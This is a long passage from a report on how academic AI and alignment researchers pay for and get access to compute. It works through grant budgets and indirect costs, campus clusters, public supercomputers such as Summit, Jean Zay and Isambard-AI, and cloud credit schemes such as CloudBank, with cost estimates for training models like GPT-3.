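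The federal government raised the equipment threshold to $10,000 in 2024 (Department of Energy, 2024), so an $8,000 workstation that used to be exempt from indirect costs can now cost a grant $12,400 at a 55% rate. Large servers remain exempt because equipment is still excluded from the base on which indirect costs are charged, according to guidance from an association of conservation districts (NACD, 2025). Universities can also charge indirect costs on the first $50,000 they pass to each partner institution, up from $25,000, but only once this change is written into their negotiated rate agreement (Bowling Green State University). The change can add up to $13,750 to the cost of a joint project when two labs pool their money.

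### What one prize-winning model cost

Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had unusually complete records of how much computing a university project used. They went through the logs of every training job behind a model they had published in 2018, which analysed the grammar of sentences and identified who did what to whom. Their paper on the model had won an award at a leading conference.

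Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, which would cost $52 to $175 to rent in the cloud. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days, as the researchers tried different designs and settings. Some jobs crashed within minutes. Together the jobs used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 58 GPUs continuously for the whole period.

Buying 58 GPUs in eight-card servers would have cost $145,000, plus about $10,000 for electricity. Strubell and colleagues estimated that this was about half the price of on-demand cloud computing, which came to $350,000. On a grant with a 55% indirect-cost rate, the cloud bill would have been $542,500, more than a small award. Buying the hardware would still have used 29% of the award.

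Buying compares less well if a lab can use the cloud's cheapest machines, which the provider may take back at any moment. Those would have cost $103,000, less than the hardware. A lab can tolerate the interruptions if its software saves its progress frequently. But the purchased GPUs would still work after the 172 days. If other projects kept them equally busy for three years, this project's share of the purchase price would be about $23,000.

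Strubell and colleagues proposed that academics pool their resources in shared computing centres at the level of funding agencies such as the NSF, with a government-funded compute cloud open to all researchers. Their calculations leave out the cost of the engineers, buildings and cooling that such a centre needs, so the real saving would be smaller. They also argued that researchers without enough compute end up working on different problems, but offered no data on how often this happens.

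The project was ordinary academic research, but it used 4.5 times as much compute as the sample budget could pay for, with compute valued at the purchase price of the hardware. The paper on its costs acknowledges support from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, IBM, the NSF and two research centres. A lab with several funders could do more than a calculation based on one grant suggests.

### The delay between idea and result

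The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020. A professor who read it and wanted to study such models could submit a small proposal to the NSF from 1 October, when the agency stopped setting deadlines for small proposals. Previously, it had accepted them only during one window of about two weeks each year. If the NSF took the six months it aims for, the money would arrive around April 2021 and last until April 2024, when GPT-4 had been out for a year.

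Suppose that the compute used for the largest training runs doubles every six months. Over the four years from the idea to the end of the grant, it grows by a factor of

2^(48/6) = 2^8 = 256

The assumption that training compute doubles every six months is fairly cautious. It implies fourfold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would give a factor of 625 over four years.

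Renting the hardware for a run the size of GPT-3 cost six to ten times less in 2026 than in 2020, equivalent to a roughly 3.5- to 5-fold drop over four years. A fixed budget therefore bought several times more computation at the end of a grant than when the professor wrote the proposal. But the amount it bought still shrank 50- to 75-fold relative to the largest runs.

The delay matters little for work on mechanisms that small models share with large ones, but it is a problem for questions about the most capable models, because a result from a three- or four-year-old model may not hold for current ones. The NSF generally lets universities move money between budget lines during a grant, so a lab could switch to a newer model if one was available, but it couldn't enlarge the grant to match. The ceiling for small grants rose 20% in two years, from $500,000 to $600,000, while at the assumed rate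 the largest training runs grew 16-fold.

### Equipment grants and AI Institutes

The NSF's Major Research Instrumentation programme made bigger awards than its core computer science programme, paying up to $4 million each for equipment in all the sciences. That was more than the $2.5 million it cost to rent the chips for a GPT-3-sized run in 2022. But each university could submit only a few applications a year, so a proposal for a GPU cluster had to compete with proposals for microscopes and telescopes, first on campus and then nationally. A university that won would normally share the machine among many groups. A lab with 5% of the time on a cluster that could finish the GPT-3 run in seven months would need almost twelve years. The grant paid for the machine, but the university had to find most of the money for the people who kept it running.

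The National AI Research Institutes, which the NSF and partner agencies began funding in 2020, each received about $20 million over five years. At 2022 prices and a 55% indirect-cost rate, training GPT-3 would have cost $3.9 million, about a fifth of an institute's total budget. But each institute was a consortium of several universities and had to pay for education and outreach as well as research. Shared equally among 30 professors, $4 million a year comes to $133,000 each, less than the $167,000 a year that a small grant provided in 2019. The first institutes also had specific research topics, such as weather forecasting, agriculture and chemistry, so spending a fifth of the budget on one language model would have taken money from the research that reviewers had approved.

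The NSF later raised the limit for large computer science projects too. HigherGov's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs, Large Projects* lists awards of $3 million to $5 million from a total of $20 million, enough for four to six projects. The NSF told applicants that proposals focused on research infrastructure were not appropriate, so they could not use an award mainly to build a cluster.

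These larger awards could have paid for GPT-3-scale pretraining only if many researchers had agreed to give up other work. They were more useful to a lab that needed a few weeks on a shared machine, if its university had one.

### Grants in 2026

The NSF has since merged its small and medium classes. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025) sets a single ceiling of $1 million over four years and describes typical projects as costing $150,000 to $250,000 a year. The programme's annual budget is $280 million for up to 600 awards, the same as in 2019, although US consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then. The programme also now covers more subjects, including computing education.

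Some experiments have become affordable as compute prices have fallen. On H100s at 2026 prices, the compute for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning costs about $14,000, or $22,000 with indirect costs. The $32,500 left in the 2019 sample budget would now cover it, as long as the chips run efficiently. Pretraining a model like GPT-3, which is now very old, would still exceed a $1 million grant. It costs about $850,000, and the university's 55% charge for indirect costs brings the total to $1.3 million.

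The Trump administration tried to cap indirect costs at 15%, and Yale was among the opponents (Ayele, 2026, *Yale Challenges NSF’s Indirect Cost Cap*). In the sample budget, a 15% rate would free $100,000 and quadruple the money for compute, but the university would lose that $100,000, part of which pays for electricity and cooling for a lab's servers. Congress blocked such a cap in its 2026 spending bills (NAICU, *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*). Universities with high rates may still be at a disadvantage, because an executive order directs agencies to favour institutions with lower ones (McDermott, *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*).

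A separate proposal could make grants less dependable. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget and about 40 agencies published draft rules that would leave indirect costs unchanged but let agencies end awards on grounds of "national interest", according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reports that political appointees would have the final say on which research gets funded. The White House cannot finalise the rules before mid-December, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). If the rules take effect, labs will have more reason to avoid the multi-year commitments that cloud companies often require for their lowest prices.

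Many alignment experiments now need only paid access to somebody else's model, not a server or cluster. Grants can probably cover this access, because the federal definition of direct costs includes services, and API fees for a particular experiment fit that description. UW–Madison's *Using Research Grant Funding for Cloud Services* allows researchers to charge commercial cloud services to grants if they follow federal cost rules, though it does not specifically address model usage. A chatbot subscription that a lab uses for many purposes, from email to programming, is harder to justify as a direct cost because it resembles the shared expenses that the rules class as indirect.

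If a university treats API fees like other services, it will also add indirect costs to them. At a 55% rate, the $38,001 in commercial API fees for Stanford's HELM evaluation would cost a grant about $58,900, still less than supporting one student for a year.

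## University clusters and public supercomputers

A small grant leaves little money for hardware, so most academics run their experiments on machines that a university or government has bought. These are usually campus clusters, which are sets of servers that many research groups share. For bigger jobs, researchers can apply for time on a public supercomputer.

### Four GPUs for a few days

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 AI researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions in several countries. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Hardly anyone rented GPUs, and 85% had no cloud budget. Price is one reason, since a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The survey spread by word of mouth,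 on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so its sample may not be representative.

Four A100s running for a week provide 672 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 730 used for the reinforcement learning on 100,000 samples described earlier. Most respondents worked at about this scale. Between 70% and 80% fine-tuned models, ran them or trained small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% reported pretraining models of up to a billion parameters.

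Two thirds of respondents rated their cluster three out of five or lower, and Khandelwal and colleagues conclude from this that most would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. A middling rating is weak support for that conclusion. Complaints about waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines, are better evidence of a shortage.

Labs could also have got more out of the GPUs they had. With ordinary settings, pretraining Pythia-1B, an open research model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues tested combinations of known methods for saving memory and time, and found that the best would cut this to 18 days. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated. An alignment researcher who wants to compare filtered and unfiltered training text needs two such runs, or 36 days, which only the better-equipped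 respondents could have managed. A single run of the 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days.

### Why the links between servers matter

In the same survey, 41% of respondents said their cluster had no multi-node support, which means one job can't use several servers together. Buying more servers for such a cluster lets more people work at once but doesn't let anyone train a bigger model. One respondent called the lack of connections "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models".

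The memory rule from earlier explains the complaint. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes, plus room for intermediate results. A server with eight 24-gigabyte gaming GPUs has 192 gigabytes. One with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for at most 40 billion parameters. A campus with ten of the A100 servers has more than twice the GPU memory needed to train a model of GPT-3's size, but can't train one if every job has to stay on one server.

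An ordinary office network is too slow for running a large model split across several servers. If five servers each hold a fifth of the weights of a GPT-3-sized model, one common method requires each server to fetch the other four fifths, or 280 gigabytes, whenever it passes a batch of text through the model. An office network that carries one gigabit per second would take 37 minutes to deliver that much data. The servers that trained BLOOM each had four links of 100 gigabits per second, which could deliver it in under six seconds.

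Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each server a block of consecutive layers, so servers only have to send each other the results at the boundaries between blocks. This works over slower links, but someone has to divide the model well and keep every server busy.

Slow or missing links between servers hinder pretraining and full fine-tuning of large models. They matter much less for interpretability work or LoRA fine-tuning, which fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs even for a model the size of GPT-3.

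### Applying for a national machine

The NSF pays for supercomputers at several universities. It allocated time on them through a programme called XSEDE until 2022, and has since used its successor, ACCESS. The time is free to the researcher and carries no indirect costs. Under XSEDE, a newcomer usually asked for a small startup allocation, used it to measure how well their program ran, and then wrote a full proposal for a committee that met four times a year. ACCESS made the early steps easier by requiring only a short description for the smallest award, which comes as credits that the researcher exchanges for time on a particular machine. The largest requests still need a full proposal.

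An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours on V100s was a reasonable size for a university group around 2020. At the speeds in the earlier table, it equals about 2,300 A100-hours, enough for three of the 730-hour reinforcement-learning experiments. Training GPT-3 took 3.55 million V100-hours, or 355 such allocations. The NSF could not easily have made an exception for one project, because even all 208 V100s on Expanse, a machine in San Diego that opened in 2020, would have needed almost two years to train GPT-3.

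The Department of Energy's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was much larger, with 4,608 servers containing six V100s each. At the speed OpenAI got from each chip, Summit's 27,648 GPUs could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in a little over five days.

Researchers competed for time on Summit mainly through INCITE. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models* describes INCITE as a joint programme with Argonne National Laboratory for high-impact research on the country's fastest supercomputers. The programme distributed about 60% of Summit's time among a few dozen projects a year. If 40 projects had shared it equally, each would have received 3.6 million GPU-hours, about as much as training GPT-3 took. The US government was thus already giving individual projects enough computing time to train a model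 of that size, but mostly for simulations in physics, chemistry and climate science.

To win such an award, a team had to show that its software could use a large part of the machine and apply about half a year before the time became available. A professor with four students and no engineers would have struggled to do this, whatever the topic. INCITE has since supported AI models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists six of its own projects with awards from INCITE or the NAIRR pilot, including models of the Earth system, turbulence and 3D images. None concerns alignment, which is unsurprising because the laboratory's staff work on physical science.

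### Queues and time limits

On a shared supercomputer, a researcher submits a job, waits for enough servers to become free, and loses them when the time limit expires. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which ran Summit, set longer limits for larger jobs. OLCF (2018) gives these:

| Servers in the job | GPUs | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 45 | up to 270 | 2 hours |
| 46 to 91 | up to 546 | 6 hours |
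| 92 to 921 | up to 5,526 | 12 hours |
| 922 to 4,608 | up to 27,648 | 24 hours |

Jobs on 922 or more servers also joined the queue as if they had already waited 10 days, or 15 days if they used at least 2,765. This priority makes sense for a machine meant for simulations too large to run elsewhere, but most alignment experiments need nearly the opposite. A student who wanted one server for a day to study the internals of a small model had to stop and queue again every two hours.

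The limits were less of a problem for a lab that could use many GPUs at once. The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT would have taken roughly 58,000 V100-hours. That is more than 100 two-hour jobs on 45 servers, but only nine jobs of up to twelve hours on 92 servers, if the software runs as efficiently on twice as many GPUs.

According to OLCF (2019), a project that used more than its allocation could still run jobs, but they lost 30 days of priority. Once the project had exceeded its allocation by more than a quarter, its jobs lost 365 days of priority and it could run only one at a time.

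Academic centres had less restrictive rules. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Scheduling Policies and Limits* allows 168 hours for a job on one server and 96 hours for a job on several. A small lab could fine-tune a modest-sized model there in a single job.

### Language models on Summit

ProtT5-XXL appears to be an example of a large model that academics trained on a public machine. It has 11 billion parameters and learned from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Besiroglu and colleagues identify it as the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) by an academically led team. They report that it used Oak Ridge supercomputers and took less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model.

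This account is wrong about the hardware, however. *ProtTrans* (2020), the paper that introduced ProtT5-XXL, lists Google's TPUs, AI chips that researchers reach through the company's cloud. The team trained only two much smaller models on Summit, with 409 million and 562 million parameters, using 5,616 GPUs, about a fifth of the machine. ProtT5-XXL is therefore evidence of what academics could do with a company's chips. One of Oak Ridge's smaller clusters also helped the project by cutting part of the data preparation from seven and a half months to under two days.

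The two small models ran efficiently on 936 servers because each GPU could hold a complete copy of the model. Language models with several billion parameters were harder to run efficiently. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the open RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, were trained on Summit. The team came from the company Together AI, several universities and the volunteer group EleutherAI.

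The team's first problem was software, because Summit's main processors were IBM Power9s and recent versions of PyTorch, the programming library most AI researchers use, no longer came ready-made for them. The team had to build PyTorch from source code and put together its own training software.

The V100s also do not support bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range of values. In the older 16-bit format, numbers can grow too large to store, which can wreck a training run. Weber and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the numbers and adjusting the weights in smaller steps, which may have made the models learn less well.

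Summit's servers were also short of memory. The six GPUs in each server had 96 gigabytes in total, less than the 112 needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Weber and colleagues therefore spread each copy of the model over 24 GPUs in four servers, which made training depend on Summit's slow links. They used 3,072 GPUs for the larger model and 1,536 for the smaller one, and found that adding more would have required changes that hurt training.

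The models were still useful. The smaller one scored 3 to 5 points higher on Stanford's HELM evaluation than other open models of similar size. The larger one, trained on a trillion tokens, scored 4.1 points lower than Meta's Llama-7B, whose training data the team had tried to reproduce. Weber and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the number format and partly to differences in the data.

Training the larger model took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13% of what GPT-3 needed. A supercomputer built for simulation could evidently train a model big enough for many alignment experiments, as long as the team included people who could rebuild the machine's software. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on V100s, so the age of the chips was not decisive.

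### How France trained BLOOM

Le Scao and colleagues trained the language model BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, using 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers for about three and a half months, a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Renting that much GPU time at the 2022 price of $2.94 per hour would have cost about $3.2 million.

By the usual formula, training on 366 billion tokens took

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

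which is 23% more than GPT-3 needed. Dividing by the GPU-hours gives about 99 useful teraFLOP/s per chip, or 32% of the peak. This is close to the 34% that the earlier cost table assumes for well-organised commercial training, so the public machine wasted little of its time.

The type of GPU made a large difference. In earlier experiments on V100s, training a model with 104 billion parameters repeatedly became unstable and eventually failed beyond recovery. Le Scao and colleagues suspected that the older 16-bit number format was the cause. The A100s they later received supported bfloat16, which solved the problem. With only V100s, the project might well have produced a smaller model.

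BLOOM's training run also had the same servers for months, with four more in reserve. One or two GPUs failed in an average week, but spare servers took over automatically, and the software saved the training progress every three hours. The worst interruptions, from a software bug and full disks, lasted 5 to 10 hours. Under Summit's 2018 rules, a job on 48 servers had to stop after six hours, so a run of 117 days would have required 468 jobs, each with its own wait in the queue.

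The team built its training software from two free packages, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, instead of writing it from scratch. But preparing for the final run took a good deal of computing. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused only 37% of the project's carbon emissions on Jean Zay, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, the whole project used about 2.7 times as much computing as the final run.

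Few academic projects could assemble all this. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that Besiroglu and colleagues counted for 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from academic institutions alone. An agency that gives one model a million GPU-hours has to turn down a hundred projects that want 10,000 each, so it needs some confidence that the run will succeed. BigScience could offer that confidence because it had over a thousand participants and the support of Hugging Face, a company with experienced engineers.

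The agency that awarded the compute was also willing to back a single very large AI project. Summit had more than 70 times as many GPUs as BLOOM used, though older ones, yet the United States produced no public counterpart to BLOOM in 2022. A lack of machines alone does not easily explain this difference. A US counterpart would also have required a team to request computing time and an agency to decide that an open language model deserved it.

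Researchers have since trained other language models on Jean Zay, including Lucie 7B, which used a 2024 GENCI grant according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Lucie has 1/25 as many parameters as BLOOM, but the difference in compute is smaller because developers now train small models on far more text. In 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a public machine. Both projects aimed to produce open models for general use. As with BLOOM, alignment researchers could benefit mainly by downloading the weights.

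### American machines in 2026

The Kempner Institute at Harvard has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) lists 1,144 GPUs in the cluster, including 384 H100s and 424 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory. Those 808 chips could do the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3 in 11 days. Kempner's standard rules allow 16 GPUs per user and 96 per account, and several users can share an account. A group using 96 H100s continuously would need 95 days for the same training.

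A Harvard group could thus, in principle, now pretrain a model of GPT-3's size within the ordinary limits. That model would be far behind the frontier, since the same 808 chips would take 49 years to do the training computation of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

The money for this cluster came from a $500 million gift by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan, not from the government. According to a Yale report that cites a senior Harvard professor, $150 million of the gift is for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. Harvard is now considering a second cluster of about the same size for the whole university. The provisional cost is roughly $25 million, equal to 25 of the largest awards that the NSF's core computer science programme now makes. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs Kempner, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs at the university was "essentially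 infinite".

Researchers elsewhere depend more on public machines. In October 2026, Georgia Tech opened its AI supercomputer, Nexus, to researchers across the country (Georgia Tech, 2026). It built Nexus with NSF support and in partnership with the University of Illinois. Nexus combines conventional supercomputing with cloud-style services, so projects can run for longer. That could help alignment researchers who need a few GPUs for weeks, which Summit's time limits made awkward.

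One new machine will not close the gap. The NSF asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study its computing systems, data storage and networks. The resulting 2026 report, *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, finds that the number of users and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment. It recommends that the NSF form partnerships with other agencies and with vendors, and concentrate on what researchers need but can't get from their own institutions. On that principle, a Harvard lab would have a weaker claim to federal machines than a college like the one a respondent described to Khandelwal and colleagues, where the only GPUs are four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

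In Australia, AI research is adding to the load on already overstretched supercomputers, and academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

The shortage is mainly of new chips. Bede, a machine shared by a group of universities in northern England, has the same architecture as Summit. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports too many applicants for its newest GPUs but too few for its older V100s, which it encourages staff to apply for. V100s are adequate for studying the internals of a small model, so, at least at Manchester, a lab that wanted to do this in August 2026 did not need to wait for better hardware.

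### The UK's AI Research Resource

Britain has tried to expand its public computing faster. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with £250 million and two supercomputers. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, while the more powerful Isambard-AI, in Bristol, uses Nvidia H100-generation chips. Academics, companies and public bodies can apply for access.

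The awards are large by the standards of the campus clusters in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from the UK's main research funder, UKRI, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-hours provide 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly three times what the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took. If generating answers slowed the chips to a third of that speed, the allocation would still cover about nine tenths of that training.

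For larger projects, UKRI has offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, from a total of 2 million, enough for 13 to 40 projects. The largest allocation is about two thirds of what pretraining GPT-3 would take on H100s. Another call, reproduced on the website Startup Networks, offered up to a million GPU-hours, more than four times what GPT-3 would need. But it was for using AI in science, with priorities such as nuclear fusion, materials and medical research, so an alignment project would have fit poorly.

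None of these awards includes money. A lab that wanted to repeat InstructGPT on Isambard-AI would still need a grant to pay its researchers and the people who write and rank answers. The labels alone would cost between $59,000 and $123,000, according to the earlier estimate. British academics may now find it easier to get computing time for an experiment like this than money for wages.

In November 2026 the British government published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that capacity met demand during the period evaluated. Most users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, though receiving free computing may have influenced their answers. The evaluation also found early signs that capacity was limiting use,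 as the government allocates more time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund.

Isambard-AI alone had around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The university lists frontier AI safety among the uses, along with dementia research and dairy farming. Neither the university nor Salmon's account of the national evaluation gives a figure for the share of the machine's time spent on safety work.

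## Cloud credits and donated access to commercial models

Researchers can also rent computers from commercial cloud providers, which often have newer chips than a campus cluster and no queue. Since 2017 the NSF and several companies have covered some of the cost through cloud credits. Companies have also given academics free use of AI chips and of the models they sell.

### How a credit works

Either a cloud provider donates cloud credits or a funding agency pays for them. The researcher estimates the project's cost with the provider's online price calculator and submits the estimate with a technical justification. After approval, the credits appear as a balance in a cloud account. Each hour on a GPU reduces the balance, and so does stored data, even when no experiment is running.

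When the balance runs out or the credit expires, the lab must find other money or stop, whereas a lab that had bought a server would still have it. The lab with credits can move its models and data elsewhere, but providers usually charge for taking data out. At nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price, downloading the 24 terabytes of recorded activations in the earlier interpretability example would cost about $2,200.

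### Donated credits for big data

In 2017 the NSF added cloud credits to BIGDATA, its programme for research on very large datasets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offered up to $3 million in credits, on top of $26.5 million in grants from the NSF and a Treasury office. The NSF's *Critical Techniques, Technologies and Methodologies for Advancing Foundations and Applications* (2016) let applicants request credits from one of the three companies, worth at most 30% of the grant and credits combined. A project with a $1 million grant could get up to $430,000 in credits. The NSF refused requests below $100,000 because it wanted the credits used for large experiments, not routine work.

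Applicants had to explain in the proposal why they needed the cloud and include a costing plan of up to three pages covering the three or four years of the project. The plan had to allow for inefficient code, errors and extra experiments. The credits did not appear in the NSF budget, so universities presumably charged no indirect costs on them.

A credit of $430,000 buys about 173,000 V100-hours at $2.48 each, the Google price used in the earlier cost estimates. The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT would have taken roughly a third of those hours, while pretraining GPT-3 took twenty times as many as the credit buys. A BIGDATA credit could therefore have paid for serious alignment experiments on a large model if one had been available to download.

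Only eight of the 21 projects that won BIGDATA awards in 2017 used the cloud option, according to HPCwire. The largest typical grant was $2 million, which allowed a credit of $857,000. Even if all eight had received that much, they would have used $6.9 million of the $9 million on offer. The supply of credits therefore did not hold researchers back, at least in that first year. But these projects began before GPT-2, so they are weak evidence of demand for work on large language models. IBM joined the scheme in 2018.

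### E-CAS

The NSF also funded a project to test whether commercial clouds suited academic science. Internet2, a non-profit that runs networks for universities, coordinated the project, Exploring Clouds for Acceleration of Science (E-CAS). Six teams started in spring 2019, each with up to $100,000 of cloud support from a single company, according to The Register's *Oracle to lure boffins with cloud credits* (2019).

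Two of the six teams went on to a second year with much more money. Internet2's *Phase 2* (2020) allowed each up to $500,000 for cloud computing and $80,000 for staff. This time, the project reimbursed the teams from invoices after they ran their experiments, instead of giving them credits in advance. Any capacity reservations had to end by September 2021.

E-CAS paid the universities' indirect costs on the cloud bills but capped each award at $831,000. At a 55% indirect cost rate, the full $580,000 would have come to $899,000, so a university with that rate had to ask for less computing or fewer staff.

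None of the six projects studied language models. The two finalists worked on particle physics at MIT and brain simulation at the State University of New York's Downstate campus. Internet2 (2020) reports that the brain researchers ran their models on more than 100,000 processor cores at once. A third team, which studies neutrinos, assembled more than 50,000 GPUs from three companies for a demonstration. That was five times as many GPUs as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. However, they were spread across 24 regions, and the links between them would have been far too slow to train one large model.

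Ravipati (2021) reports in *Exploring Clouds for Acceleration of Science* that all six teams would have preferred more funding for staff and students, and that most applicants were from research-intensive universities. Internet2 also surveyed university IT and research leaders, whose complaints included fear of overspending and too few credits to finish the work.

### CloudBank

The NSF's longest-running answer has been CloudBank, an intermediary between researchers and cloud companies. Before setting it up, the agency heard from computer scientists who could not predict their cloud bills or understand the prices. NSF's *Enabling Access to Cloud Computing Resources for CISE Research and Education* (2018) offered up to $5 million over five years to an organisation that would negotiate with the companies, manage accounts and train users. UC San Diego, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington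 won the award in 2019.

CloudBank pays the cloud companies' monthly bills, so the money for computing never passes through the researcher's university. The NSF also prohibited indirect costs on this money, so a $10,000 award buys $10,000 of computing. However, the original $5 million included up to $4.25 million for running CloudBank and only $750,000 for computing, an amount the NSF could increase later.

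At first, researchers asked for CloudBank money as part of a new grant proposal. From 2022, anyone with an active NSF computer science grant could apply at any time, under NSF's *Cloud Computing for CISE Grantees*. This suited a fast-moving field much better, because a lab whose grant began before the release of OPT-175B could request computing for that model without waiting for another grant.

By May 2024 CloudBank had made 350 awards, 227 of them related to AI. *CloudBank at Five Years* (Fatland, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI projects spent 64% of their computing money on GPUs. Take-up was still modest a year after one of CloudBank's leaders emailed 5,000 grant holders about the service in March 2023. The paper lists language models among the topics but gives no figure for alignment.

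The awards could also be very small. In September 2024 CloudBank reopened the scheme to existing grant holders with a limit of $5,000 per six months, according to UCF's *NSF DCL 22-087 funding available to current CISE awardees* (2024). At the 2022 price of $2.94, $5,000 buys about 1,700 A100-hours, or four GPUs for 18 days. More convenient services can cost more. Replicate's *gpt-j-6b* lists a price of $0.0056 per second for four A100s, or about $5 per GPU-hour, which would cut the total to 1,000 hours. Either total covers at least one of the small reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier, at 730 hours, but most campus clusters could support that too. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, 85% of respondents had no cloud budget.

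CloudBank's second phase began in August 2025 and runs until July 2030, and by June 2026 the NSF had raised the award from $20 million to $37 million, according to HigherGov's *CloudBank 2*. Researchers now apply through ACCESS, the national supercomputing programme, or through the NAIRR pilot. Clemson University's *NSF CloudBank* gives the yearly limits under ACCESS as $10,000, $37,500 or $75,000, depending on the type of request. The table converts these and the earlier credits into GPU-hours at the report's standard prices.

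| Scheme | Largest credit per project | Chip and hourly price | GPU-hours | Share of a GPT-3-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGDATA, 2017 | $430,000 (with a $1 million grant) | V100, $2.48 | 173,000 | 5% |
| E-CAS, second year | $500,000 | V100, $2.48 | 202,000 | 6% |
| CloudBank, 2024 | $5,000 per six months | A100, $2.94 | 1,700 | 0.2% |
| CloudBank, smallest ACCESS award | $10,000 a year | H100, $3.85 | 2,600 | 1% |
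| CloudBank, middle award | $37,500 a year | H100, $3.85 | 9,700 | 4% |
| CloudBank, largest award | $75,000 a year | H100, $3.85 | 19,500 | 9% |

None of these credits came close to paying for pretraining at GPT-3's scale, but some can pay for fine-tuning. The compute for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning costs about $14,000 on H100s, which the middle CloudBank award now covers. If generating answers slowed the chips to a third of the assumed speed, a lab would need the largest award.

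But CloudBank discourages this kind of use. ACCESS's *CloudBank Research* recommends it for modest-scale AI work but not for GPU-intensive jobs, which cost less on the national machines. This advice is sensible for a lab that can wait in a queue, but it also means the main federal cloud scheme is no longer intended to provide compute for large-model experiments.

### Google's free chips

Google has gone much further than the credit schemes by lending researchers its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* announced a cluster of 1,000 TPU devices in 2017, each capable of up to 180 teraFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster could have done the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3, released three years later, in about 50 days, though Google was sharing it among many projects.

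The programme is now called the TPU Research Cloud and still offers more than 1,000 devices. Anyone can apply through an online form, without writing a grant proposal. Successful applicants receive a temporary quota of free TPUs, with no indirect costs on the chips, but they pay for storage and for the ordinary computers that control them. In return, Google's *FAQ* requires applicants who receive TPUs to share their research publicly, send Google detailed feedback and follow its AI Principles.

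An early result of donated computing was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The volunteer group EleutherAI released it in 2021 after about five weeks of training on TPUs. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) describes its performance as comparable to a GPT-3 model of similar size. Wang and Komatsuzaki (2021) acknowledge in *GPT-J-6B* that they could not have done the project without Google's computing. Academics could download the model's weights and study its internals a year before Meta released OPT.

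A university-based team has since trained a much larger model this way. Marin, an open lab that started at Stanford, spent the summer of 2025 training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6.4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6.437 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

or almost four times as much as GPT-3. On rented H100s it would take about 870,000 GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million, more than three times the largest award in the NSF's core computer science programme.

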